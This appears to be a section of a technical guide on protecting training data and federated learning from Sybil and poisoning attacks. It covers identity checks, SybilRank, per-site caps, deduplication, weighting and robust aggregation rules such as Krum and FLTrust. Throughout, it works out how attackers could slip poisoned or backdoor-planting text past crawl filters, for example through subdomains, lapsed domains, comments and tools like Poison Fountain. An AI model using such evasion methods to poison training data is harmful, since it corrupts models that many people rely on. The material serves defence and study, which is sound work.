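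Whether World protects its users' privacy is disputed. MPost's *Introducing The New World ID* describes a redesign that uses one-time codes to stop anyone from linking a person's separate uses of their World ID, but this is the company's account of its own system. Regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have banned World or taken action against it. Spain's data protection authority stopped World from processing personal data after more than 400,000 people there had registered. A developer who relied on World could lose all their verified users in a country because of one ruling.

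World also lets people delegate their proofs to AI agents, as ETV Bharat's *World, Sam Altman's Eye-Scan Startup, To Help Banks Spot AI Agents* (2026) describes. The proof then shows that a person authorised the agent, but not that a person wrote the review or chose the label. A system that accepts delegated proofs should count all of one person's agents as a single source.

Governments are building alternatives based on official documents. British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues propose, and the European Union requires its members to offer digital identity wallets. Italy opened its wallet to the public in November 2026, but Czechia does not expect to have one until the end of 2027, about a year after the deadline, Biometric Update reported. A wallet that can hold a driving licence may not keep its user anonymous, so a developer needs to check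 whether it can prove that a user is a distinct person without revealing who they are.

### How SybilRank spreads trust

A trust graph maps who knows whom. It relies on accounts vouching for one another, which the third step of Douceur's argument seems to rule out. The graph avoids this problem by starting from accounts the operator has verified and limiting how much trust can pass along each link.

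Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed a method called SybilRank for social networks in which both people must agree to a link. They assumed that an attacker can freely create false accounts and link them to each other, but that few honest users will accept links from them. The method has four steps:

1. The operator verifies some accounts by hand and divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them.
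2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its neighbours and receives new trust from them. The new trust of account v is therefore the sum, over all its neighbours u, of (u's trust) ÷ (u's number of links).
3. The operator stops after a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of accounts.
4. The operator divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result. Human reviewers begin at the bottom.

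Suppose four honest accounts, A to D, are all linked to one another, and three false accounts, X, Y and Z, are also all linked to one another. The only link between the two groups is between D and X. The operator verifies A and gives it 108 units of trust.

| Account | Links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final trust per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 108 | 0 | 33 | 20 | 6.7 |
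| B and C (each) | 3 | 0 | 36 | 21 | 24 | 8.0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 28 | 7.0 |
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Y and Z (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

All the trust the false accounts hold came through D's link to X, so they rank well below the honest ones. The operator stops after a few rounds because, if the rounds continued indefinitely, trust would keep flowing across that link until every account had 5.4 units per link, and the ranking would no longer separate false accounts from honest ones. Dividing by the number of links prevents an attacker from raising an account's rank just by linking it to many other false accounts.

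Cao and colleagues proved that the number of false accounts that can outrank honest ones is at most proportional to g log n, where g is the number of links between honest and false accounts and n is the number of accounts in the network. This limit holds however many false accounts the attacker creates, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting honest users to accept its requests. In a network of 11 million accounts, log n is about 23 in base 2, so one accepted request might let in a few dozen false accounts, though the theorem doesn't give an exact number.

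The proof assumes that the attacker's links go to random honest users. An attacker who befriends people close to the verified accounts can collect more trust. The proof also assumes that trust spreads through the honest part of the network in about log n rounds, but some real networks take longer. Honest people in a remote group may then receive too little trust and be mistaken for fake accounts, so the operator should verify accounts in every large community.

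The researchers tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, using the links between its users as of August 2011. Hand-checked samples suggested that almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported for abuse were fake. The researchers estimated that reviewers could find 180,000 fake accounts in 570 hours using the ranking, compared with 10,300 hours using user reports.

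### When honest users accept strangers

SybilRank weakens each time an honest user accepts a stranger's request. If A and B in the example also accept requests from Y and Z, then after three rounds Y has 6.1 units of trust per link, more than any honest account. Such a small network exaggerates the effect, but Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook accounts and 5,000 false ones. With 1,500 links between the two groups, a random honest account outranked a random false one only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

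The same thing happened on Tuenti. Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the proportion of false ones dropped sharply to about 50% and then to about 10%, because false accounts that had befriended many real users ranked higher. Tuenti may also have been an unusually favourable test. People could join only by invitation, so every false account began with at least one link, often to another false account. On Renren, a Chinese network, 70% of the false accounts that another team detected had no links to other false accounts.

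Later systems tried to make accepted friend requests less useful to attackers. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) added negative feedback from users, so that a false account cannot rely only on the people who accepted it. Íntegro (Boshmaf, 2016) predicts which real users are likely to befriend false accounts and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which, on Facebook data, could detect new false accounts after only a few friend requests, partly from how the recipients responded. That would help with new users, whom the Tuenti test left out because they had so few links.

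These tests all predate chatbots that can hold a plausible conversation with thousands of people at once. Attackers can probably befriend users with less effort now, so an operator should test how many requests from strangers its users accept before relying on a per-link guarantee.

### Rented and stolen identities

An attacker can hire 250 real people or buy access to their accounts. Even a perfect proof-of-personhood system would accept them as 250 separate sources, because each credential belongs to a different real person.

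Cao and colleagues cite a report that 1.5 million false or stolen Facebook accounts were for sale in February 2010. Adler and colleagues warn that personhood credentials could lead to "authentication farms", where people pass checks on behalf of bots. World, which scans people's irises, has offered them cryptocurrency to enrol. One critic, the head of another security company, gave the example of a 19-year-old in Nairobi signing up for $40 in tokens. If that is enough to persuade someone to enrol, a similar sum might persuade some people to lend out their credentials, though nobody appears to have measured the price.

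If a service makes people verify themselves again at intervals, an attacker who buys a verified account has to keep paying the real holder to come back for each check. More frequent checks make this more expensive but also inconvenience honest users, so a service can ask for a new check only before an action that matters, such as a vote that will train a model. It also needs to monitor accounts after they pass, for instance by comparing their behaviour, which a later section covers.

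### Which check suits which opening

None of the four checks works well for websites. A domain registry ensures no two sites have the same name, but lets one owner hold hundreds, as the operator of the Pravda network does. A personhood check on each site's owner would show that a person registered it, but that person might be one of many employees of the same propaganda agency.

Links between sites are also weaker evidence than friendships, since anyone can link to another site without its consent. TrustRank, a method for ranking web pages, spreads trust much as SybilRank does, but it repeatedly returns trust to the starting points and does not divide each page's trust by its number of links. EigenTrust, designed to rate computers in file-sharing networks, uses the same basic mechanism. In simulations with EigenTrust, Cao and colleagues found that attackers could raise their accounts' ranks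 by adding links among them. A group of sites that endorse one another could gain in the same way.

To judge whether sites are independent, a developer can check who owns and funds them and whether they publish original reporting or copy other sites. When this is unclear, counting a group of similar new domains as one source is safer than counting each separately.

| Opening | Check to start with | What can still get through |
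|---|---|---|
| Product ratings | Proof of purchase, with low weight for new accounts | Paid reviewers and refunded purchases |
| Crowdsourced labels | A personhood or document check at sign-up and again before payment | Rented accounts and workers who let software answer |
| Traffic maps | A device key that software cannot imitate | Shelves of real phones |
| Federated clients | A device key, with one registration per device | Hijacked devices and bulk purchases |
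| Feedback and votes | A login for ordinary feedback, proof of personhood for votes that train a model | People paid to vote |
| Accounts on a social network | A trust graph to decide which accounts people review first | False accounts with many honest friends |
| Websites | Research into ownership and the origin of the text | Hidden owners and campaigns that use a single site |

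## Sample so that no source dominates

Identity checks work poorly for websites, so a developer who trains on web text depends heavily on choosing how much to take from each site. In a hypothetical crawl, 50,000 honest sites supply 20 pages each, for a total of 1,000,000 pages. If a hostile operator adds one site with 100,000 pages, that site is one of 50,001 sources but supplies 9.1% of the 1,100,000 pages.

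### Caps per source

A cap limits how many pages the developer takes from any one site. With a cap of 50, the hostile site's share falls to 50 in 1,000,050, or 0.005%, and no honest pages are dropped. The operator can get back to 9.1% by spreading the same 100,000 pages over 2,000 sites. If a domain costs $10, another invented figure, that raises the cost of the attack from $10 to $20,000.

| Cap per site | Honest pages kept | Hostile sites needed for 9.1% | Price |
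|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1 | $10 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 5,000 | $50,000 |

The attack costs the same in the last two rows because a cap below 20 reduces the contributions of honest and hostile sites alike. Tightening the cap further discards honest data without making the attack more expensive.

A cap only forces an attacker to get more identities, so it gives little protection when new ones are cheap. If the software counts each subdomain as a separate source, an attacker who owns one domain can create 2,000 subdomains at no extra charge, and the price of the attack falls back to $10. The attacker could also leave comments on honest sites, because a per-site cap counts comments as the site owner's text. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately, so that developers can drop them or filter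 them more strictly.

Caps also limit an attacker's share of the data much better than they limit the number of poisoned pages. Five hostile sites with 50 pages each would cost $50. If every page survived filtering, they would supply 250 pages, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments described earlier.

The cap should count text as well as pages. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, processed 26 crawls of German university websites and found that ten domains supplied 36% of the tokens from web pages but only 5% of the pages. Counting only pages would underestimate those domains' weight by a factor of about seven.

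Who chooses the pages within the cap also matters. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a dataset for web-browsing agents that keeps up to 100 addresses per site, chosen partly by the priority and update frequency listed in the site's sitemap. Site owners write their sitemaps, so a hostile owner could pick which 100 pages are kept. Choosing the pages at random would prevent this.

### Limits that depend on a site's rank

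*URL seeds?* (Allison and Nagel, 2024), an exchange on Common Crawl's mailing list, describes the crawl as a stratified sample in which each registered domain is sampled separately and its rank sets the size of its sample. Because the limit applies to the whole registered domain, a site can't get around it by adding subdomains. *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Nagel, 2022) adds that a random factor helps decide which new addresses enter the crawler's list.

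The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which adds up 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links it takes to get from each one to the site being ranked. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes this as harder to manipulate than PageRank, an older measure in which a page's score depends on the scores of the pages linking to it. In the invented crawl, 2,000 hostile sites that all link to one favoured site raise its score by 2,000. A single link from an honest site that all the others reach in three steps puts them four steps from the favoured site and adds about 50,000/4, or 12,500, roughly six times as much as the hostile sites add together. An attacker may be able to buy such links by registering a lapsed domain that other sites still link to.

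If low rank reduced a new site's limit from 50 pages to 5, the operator would need 20,000 sites, which would cost $200,000. Honest new sites would face the same limit.

### Small communities and large reliable sources

Real sites vary far more in size than those in the example. In a 200-billion-token part of Common Crawl, *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer. A cap of 1,000 documents per domain would affect only about one domain in 800, but these probably include major reference works and news archives as well as spam. A cap of 50 would give a medical encyclopedia with 60,000 pages no more weight than a hobby site with 50.

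A developer can exempt large sources after checking them, but the exemption should cover only the parts that each site's own staff edit, as with the university sites discussed earlier.

Caps can hurt a minority whose writing is concentrated in one place. Suppose 5,000 pages in the crawl are in a small language, and 4,000 of them are on one community site. A cap of 50 pages per site leaves 1,050, so the language falls from 0.5% of the crawl to about 0.1%. This increases η, the gap between the honest data and the true distribution, even if there is no attacker. Setting the cap separately for each language would avoid much of the loss.

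Limits based on domain rank can fail for both low-ranking and high-ranking domains. According to *New to Common Crawl*, another mailing-list exchange, the crawler includes low-ranking domains with low probability and excludes about 350,000 known spam domains. Common Crawl also warns that high-ranking domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler obeys sites' restrictions and is designed not to overload their servers.

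### Removing near-duplicates

Deduplication finds groups of nearly identical documents and usually keeps one from each. It complements a per-site cap because it works across sites. If 2,000 hostile sites all carried the same 50 pages, a cap would let through 100,000 pages, but deduplication would leave 50.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, uses a common method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. The software calculates 14 groups of eight numbers from each document, and two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. Any one number agrees with probability s, so the chance of a match is

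1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method matches two documents about 92% of the time when their similarity is 0.8, but only about 5% of the time when it is 0.5. It assumes that mass-produced pages share long stretches of wording, so it can miss pages in which a language model repeats the same claim in different words.

How much planted text deduplication removes depends on how much the text repeats. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of the poisoning service Poison Fountain, the crawler trap Nepenthes and a blogger's home-made trap through Common Crawl. The home-made trap reused a small pool of pages, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two generated new text, and deduplication removed 16 of their 525 captures. If the hostile site's 100,000 pages shrank at the home-made trap's rate, the site would still hold 3.0% of the crawl,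 and at the other tools' rate it would hold 8.8%.

The rule for choosing which copy to keep also needs care, because an attacker could copy a reliable article and change one figure, and deduplication might delete the original. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safer rule, which ranks the copies by source priority and document quality and removes the lower-ranked one.

Some developers treat the number of copies of a document as a sign of its value. FineWeb2 records the size of each group of duplicates and uses it to decide which documents to repeat in training. This can help if people copy good pages more often, but an attacker with many sites could get a planted page repeated by copying it to all of them. Counting independent owners instead of copies would reduce the risk.

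### Quotas by known population groups

With quotas, the developer uses outside figures, such as census counts, to decide in advance how much of the data each group should supply. This method assumes that the figures are right and that an attacker cannot easily pose as a member of the group.

Suppose 20,000 of the honest pages in the crawl, or 2%, are in a small language, and the hostile site publishes all its 100,000 pages in it. Without a quota, the language grows to 10.9% of the crawl. A quota of 20,000 pages restores it to 2%, but a random selection from the 120,000 available would include about 16,700 hostile ones. The quota therefore cuts the attacker's share of the whole crawl from 9.1% to 1.7%, but 83% of the sampled pages in that language are still hostile.

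Adding a cap of 50 pages per site cuts the hostile share of pages in the language to 0.25%. The operator would then need 400 sites, at $4,000, to supply half of those pages, compared with 20,000 sites and $200,000 for half the whole crawl, so small groups remain cheaper to attack. A developer who doubles a group's quota because its members publish little online also doubles the weight of anything planted in that group's data, so such groups need stricter checks on new sources.

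*CuraWeb* (2026) compared its dataset with four others and reported that its own had the most balanced mix of subjects, with the three largest categories making up only 26.5%. An even mix keeps one subject from crowding out the rest, but it isn't necessarily the right quota, because people may not need information about every subject equally often.

### Weighting pages towards a reference sample

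A developer can also keep every page but give over-represented kinds less influence. For each kind of case x, the importance weight is

w(x) = p_true(x) / p_train(x)

where p_true(x) is its frequency in the true distribution and p_train(x) its frequency in the training distribution. During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each example by its weight. Since p_train(x) · w(x) = p_true(x), the average penalty is then the one that correctly proportioned data would give. Nobody knows p_true exactly, so the developer estimates it from a reference sample.

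Suppose a reference sample shows that 1% of pages should be about vaccines. If the crawl contains 10,000 honest pages about vaccines and the hostile site adds 100,000 more, the subject rises to 10% of the crawl.

| Subject | p_true | p_train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

The weights return pages about vaccines to 1% of the data and reduce the attacker's share from 9.1% to 0.9%. But ten in every eleven pages about vaccines are still hostile, because the attacker's pages have the same weight as the others on that subject. Weighting corrects the proportions between categories and relies on the examples within each category being sound.

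The developer could use finer categories and give pages that make a particular false claim their own weight. But if only one honest page in 10,000 makes that claim, a reference sample of 10,000 verified pages would contain about one example, too few for a reliable estimate. Weighting also cannot restore pages missing from the crawl, such as those from news sites that block crawlers, because p_train(x) is zero for them.

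### Weighting whole sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, avoid the need for categories by giving each source a single weight. They measure how far source i is from the reference sample by a discrepancy:

dᵢ = the largest value of |error of h on source i − error of h on the reference sample|

where h ranges over all the models the developer is willing to consider. If some model does well on the reference sample and badly on the source, or the reverse, the discrepancy is large. The method then chooses weights αᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimise

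Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ · √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the reference sample. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces the effect of chance. The developer chooses λ by testing different values on the reference sample, then trains on the weighted data.

For example, suppose a reference sample and two websites each supply 100 labelled examples, with discrepancies of 0, 0.05 and 0.40 respectively. With λ = 1, the weights are 69%, 31% and 0%, so the method ignores the second website. With λ = 10, they are 42%, 39% and 18%. With a very large λ, the method trusts all the data equally, and with a very small one, it uses only the reference sample.

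In one experiment, the researchers predicted whether reviews of 957 Amazon products were positive. For each product, they used 100 of its reviews as the reference sample and 100 reviews of every other product as untrusted sources. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the reference sample alone and 31.2% for all the data combined. The improvement is small, but the results show that adding data indiscriminately can be worse than adding none.

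A second experiment used animal pictures in 59 untrusted groups and one trusted group. The researchers corrupted untrusted groups in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. Methods based on medians failed once most groups were corrupt, while this method kept using the remaining good groups. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as training on the trusted group alone. The trusted group serves as a reference sample, which lets the method work even when more than half the sources are false.

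These corruptions were crude, and none came from an adaptive attacker. If a hostile source matches the reference sample except for 1% of its examples, its true discrepancy cannot exceed 0.01 when errors are scored from 0 to 1. With 100 examples, chance alone can easily produce a larger difference. The method would therefore give the source substantial weight, and a large source could still supply enough poison for a backdoor. Small sources are also hard to judge, so a developer would have to group the crawl's 20-page sites before measuring them.

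The experiments used simple linear models, but it has since proved easy to make planted text resemble trusted text in language-model data too. Many developers use quality classifiers, which score documents by features such as how educational they seem. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier from the DCLM dataset directly, it scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

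### Unpredictable and repeated collection

Crawling at random times helps against planted material that soon disappears, such as the Wikipedia edits described earlier, which were timed for a snapshot. If volunteers repair an edit within an hour and the crawler visits at a random moment in a 30-day month, the edit has at most one chance in 720 of being collected. The hostile site's pages stay online all month, so random timing doesn't keep them out.

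A developer can also collect a page several times and keep only text that remains. This assumes that planted material is short-lived and honest material is not. But of the 111 million distinct web texts that Idahl and colleagues collected, only 32% appeared in two or more of the half-yearly crawls, partly because each crawl reaches only about half of the available pages. A strict rule would therefore discard most of the collection. Common Crawl (2026) also visits rarely changing pages less and less often, so a page missing from a crawl may be stable. Bait can also persist. Zhang and colleagues traced three tools and found output from each in at least two monthly crawls.

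Comparing visits is more useful for deciding which pages to inspect. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page as riskier if new user comments have appeared since the last crawl. A page whose whole text changes on every visit is also worth inspecting, since Poison Fountain generates new text for each request.

Integrity checks detect changes made to data after it is collected. The developer calculates a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and anyone who downloads the item later can check their copy against it. This would expose the replaced images in the lapsed-domain attack on web-scale datasets described earlier. But it would also reject images that their owners had harmlessly resized, and it would miss pages that were already poisoned when first collected.

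Hashes cannot reveal data that someone adds without recording it. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes tamper-proof tracking of everything that goes into training, so that an employee or intruder cannot insert untracked data. In what it calls a rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Forethought says it suspects that leading AI companies do not yet do this. A complete record would also let investigators search the data after training.

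### What dataset builders do

Builders of open datasets deduplicate mainly to save computing power and improve the models, and they disagree about how far to go. *FineWeb2* deduplicates each language as a whole. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a Portuguese project, deduplicates each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page that stays online can enter the data several times. *MixtureVitae* (2025) deliberately keeps near-duplicates found in different datasets for variety, citing an earlier project whose models became worse after global deduplication. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines two web datasets without removing the overlap, so a planted page in both would count twice.

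Repeating a source in the final mix can further multiply any poison in it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from Common Crawl. The mix repeats a collection of mathematical web pages, expanding it from 34.1 billion tokens to 152 billion. A document planted in that collection would appear more than four times on average, so a developer should inspect a source more closely before repeating it.

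Records of where text comes from are improving but uneven. Idahl and colleagues keep the addresses, capture times and earlier versions of every text, even after removing duplicates. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) selects its question-and-answer datasets by manually checking their source and licence, and excludes text written by models. *OPEN-1B* shuffles its documents in a reproducible order, which helps an auditor work out what the model was trained on and when. A licence or an address lets a developer find everything else from a source that turns out to be hostile, though it does not prove that a text is true.

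Two studies have measured how well this processing removes planted text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, adding deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived. Zhang and colleagues reproduced four public filtering systems and ran the tools' output through them.

| Material | Filtering system | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's computer code | StarCoder2 | 93.6% |
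| Real code from GitHub | StarCoder2 | 95.0% |
| Poison Fountain's text | C4 | 50.8% |
| Poison Fountain's text | FineWeb | 13.0% |
| Poison Fountain's text | DCLM | 0.1% |

The DCLM result is less reassuring than it looks, because that system also removed 99.8% of the raw crawl. The filters selected text by its form rather than its accuracy. Three people checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found faults such as broken logic in 66.5% of the files, and in 65.2% of those that passed the filters. Changing one detail of the page format in a rebuilt version of the home-made trap raised its survival rate under FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%.

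The researchers searched two crawls from FineWeb, a released dataset, and found one page from Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. They did not train a model on any of the material, so the effect of that page is unknown. No published experiment appears to compare otherwise identical models trained on poisoned data with and without a source cap or deduplication.

The same study gives some indirect support for caps. Zhang and colleagues looked for hostile sites partly by reading posts in which people disclosed them, and found 564 distinct documents from three such sites. They found another 4,353 from two sites that none of the posts mentioned, both run by the developer of a trap called Iocaine. A blocklist built from the posts would have missed those two sites, while a cap of 50 documents per site would have cut their contribution to at most 100.

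## Combine contributions so that a minority cannot steer the result

Caps and quotas limit how much data each source supplies, but the system must still combine the accepted data into one result. Most systems take an average, which a single contribution can move any distance. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a dishonest minority can move only a little. In federated learning, the server applies the rule to the clients' updates in every round, and a rating site can apply it to its users' scores.

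### The median and the trimmed mean

Suppose seven honest sources report 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. Three Sybils then report 3.0 each, which raises the mean to 1.6. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 1.15. A trimmed mean that drops the three lowest and three highest values leaves 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which also average 1.15.

Both rules miss 1.0 because the Sybils still take up three places at the top of the order. But if the Sybils reported 3 million instead of 3, both rules would still return 1.15, while the mean would be about 900,000. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the contributions, such as an average, can tolerate even one participant who can send anything. For example, if seven values add up to 7, an eighth participant can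 make the average 5 by reporting 33.

The protection ends when the Sybils outnumber the honest sources. With seven of each, the median is 2.15, halfway between 1.3 and 3.0, and an eighth Sybil moves it to 3.0.

A model update contains one number for every parameter, often millions of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which also treats each parameter separately. The server removes a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. That fraction must be at least the attacker's share, ε, so the defender has to set an upper limit on ε in advance, which the median doesn't require.

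With n sources and k examples per source, the error of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

ε/√k + 1/√(kn)

according to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The first term shrinks with k in the same way as the Qiao–Valiant floor. The median needs weaker assumptions about the honest data but adds an error of about 1/k. If ε is 0.1 and each source has 100 examples, ε/√k and 1/k are both 0.01, so the extra error matters mainly when sources are small.

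Both rules get worse as the number of parameters, d, grows. An attacker can shift every parameter slightly, and equal shifts in all d parameters move the whole update √d times as far as a shift in one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the errors assuming only a limit σ on how much honest updates vary in any one direction. The coordinate-wise rules can then be wrong by about σ√(εd), while the best methods achieve about σ√ε. With a million parameters, the first error is 1,000 times the second. The coordinate-wise rules therefore suit ratings and other problems with few parameters better than large neural networks.

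### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of separate parameters. It assumes that at most f of the n updates are dishonest.

1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

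The method relies on honest updates being close together. The original version requires n to be at least 2f + 3. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a later version that counts one more neighbour and works whenever f is less than half of n. In the example, with f = 3, the later version scores the value 1.0 at 0.28 and each Sybil at 13.74, so it returns 1.0, the correct answer.

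Krum keeps only one update, so it discards most of the honest data. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 7 in the example, it averages the seven honest values and also returns 1.0. Both methods compare every pair of updates, so a server with 1,000 clients must calculate almost 500,000 distances in each round.

The original proof for Krum also requires the honest updates to be close to one another. By the formula in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), if 10 of 100 clients are dishonest, the typical random variation in an honest update must be less than about 1/21 of the length of the average update. This condition becomes harder to meet late in training, when the average update shrinks but the random variation may not.

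Practitioners have generally preferred Multi-Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proved that its later version keeps the result within a limited distance of the honest mean. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, calculated new limits on the worst-case error of both Krum and Multi-Krum. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient, κ*, which is the largest possible value of

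(distance from the result to the honest mean)² / (variance of the honest updates)

A lower κ* is better. For 100 clients with 10 dishonest ones, their formulas give a κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages 90 updates. The ranges overlap, so the analysis does not establish that Multi-Krum is better in the worst case. In the comparisons that Bareilles and colleagues cite, Multi-Krum is more robust and trains faster.

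### Filtering out suspicious variation

A minority can move an average far only by sending values far from the others, which increases the variance. If a share ε of the updates lies at a distance D from the honest mean, the overall mean moves by ε·D and the variance in that direction grows by about ε(1 − ε)D². If ε is 0.1 and the honest variance is 1, moving the mean by 1 requires D = 10 and adds 9 to the variance, which is easy to detect. Moving it by 0.1 adds only 0.09.

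Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, describe how a filter uses this:

1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Find the direction in which the weighted points vary most. If the variance is no higher than honest data would produce, return the weighted mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, score each point by how much it adds to the variance in that direction.
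4. Reduce the weight of the points with high scores, or remove them, and go back to step 2.

The ten values in the example have a variance of 0.87, compared with 0.04 for the honest values alone. Each Sybil is 1.4 from the mean of 1.6, while the furthest honest value is 0.9 from it. A filter that repeatedly removes the value furthest from the mean, until the variance is below 0.05, removes the three Sybils and returns 1.0.

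The filter searches all directions, including combinations of parameters, so many small shifts in separate parameters can add up to one it can detect. This is how such methods avoid the √d penalty. But the defender has to know roughly how much honest data should vary. Filters also fail when the attacker has a majority. With eight Sybils at 3.0, the overall mean is 2.07, and the value furthest from it is the honest 0.7. Removing that value moves the mean closer to 3.0, so the next value removed is also honest, and the filter eventually removes all seven honest values.

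### Filtering whole batches

When each source supplies a batch of k samples, the defender can calculate the expected variance of the sources' averages instead of guessing it. If a share r of all ratings are positive and each buyer rates k purchases, the buyers' averages should have a variance of r(1 − r)/k. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) uses this formula to build a filter.

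Suppose 90% of buyers are honest and satisfied with 70% of their purchases. The other 10% are Sybils that report satisfaction with only 20%. Everyone rates 100 purchases. The average is 65%, for which the formula gives a variance of 0.0023. The actual variance is about 0.025, eleven times as high, which shows that some batches come from a different distribution.

With more than two outcomes, such as the next word on a phone keyboard, the filter looks for the group of outcomes whose variance most exceeds the predicted variance. It takes the median frequency of that group across batches. A batch close to the median gets a corruption score of zero, and any other batch gets the square of its distance from the median. The filter then deletes batches at random, with higher-scoring batches more likely to be deleted, until the total score is low enough. It repeats the search until no group of outcomes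 has much more variance than expected, and then pools the remaining batches.

Jain and Orlitsky proved that each deleted batch has at least a 95% chance of being dishonest, and that the filter almost certainly keeps most of the honest ones. The final error is at most proportional to

η + ε·√(ln(1/ε)/k)

where η is the honest variation between sources. This is close to the Qiao–Valiant floor, and the filter runs much faster than the method that Qiao and Valiant had proposed, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Their guarantee also applied only when fewer than one batch in 900 was dishonest. The new filter can work for any ε below one half, although the detailed proof covers only values up to 0.4.

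The constants in the proof are too large to be useful for small batches. With η = 0, ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the proof guarantees only that the error is at most 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. The proof's scoring rule would also give a score of zero to any batch less than 68 percentage points from the median, so it would not detect the Sybils in the example above. Jain and Orlitsky used a small simulation to choose the settings for their experiments, and other users would have to do the same.

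The experiments were more encouraging than the proof. With 1,000 samples per batch, 200 possible outcomes and 40% of batches dishonest, the filter's estimate was almost as accurate as one made from the honest batches alone. The estimate was still good with 49% of batches dishonest. The data were synthetic, and all the honest batches came from the same distribution.

*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020), a later paper by Jain and Orlitsky, extended the theory to continuous data and classification. For many problems, their general method takes too long to run. The paper's efficient classifier works only on a single number and predicts yes when that number falls within certain intervals, so it is much simpler than a neural network.

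### Comparing updates with a reference sample

All the rules so far need an honest majority because they judge contributions only by comparing them with one another. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server its own evidence, a reference sample of about 100 verified examples. (Their Cao is not the one who led the work on SybilRank.) In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on the reference sample and records the resulting update.
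2. It calculates the cosine of the angle between each client's update and its own. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
3. It uses the cosine as a trust score but changes negative scores to zero.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

If an attacker sends an update that is 50 times too long and points in the opposite direction, the server gives it zero weight. If the cosine is 0.5 instead, the server shrinks the update to normal length and gives it half the weight of a perfectly matching one.

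The researchers tested the method with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not know. The first four rows show the percentage of test pictures that the model misclassified. The last row covers attackers who planted a backdoor and magnified their updates, and shows how often the trigger worked.

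| | Average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Attack designed for Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Attack designed for trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Backdoor success | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

An error of 90% is no better than guessing among ten classes. Krum's 54% error without any attack shows how much accuracy a robust rule can lose when honest clients have different data.

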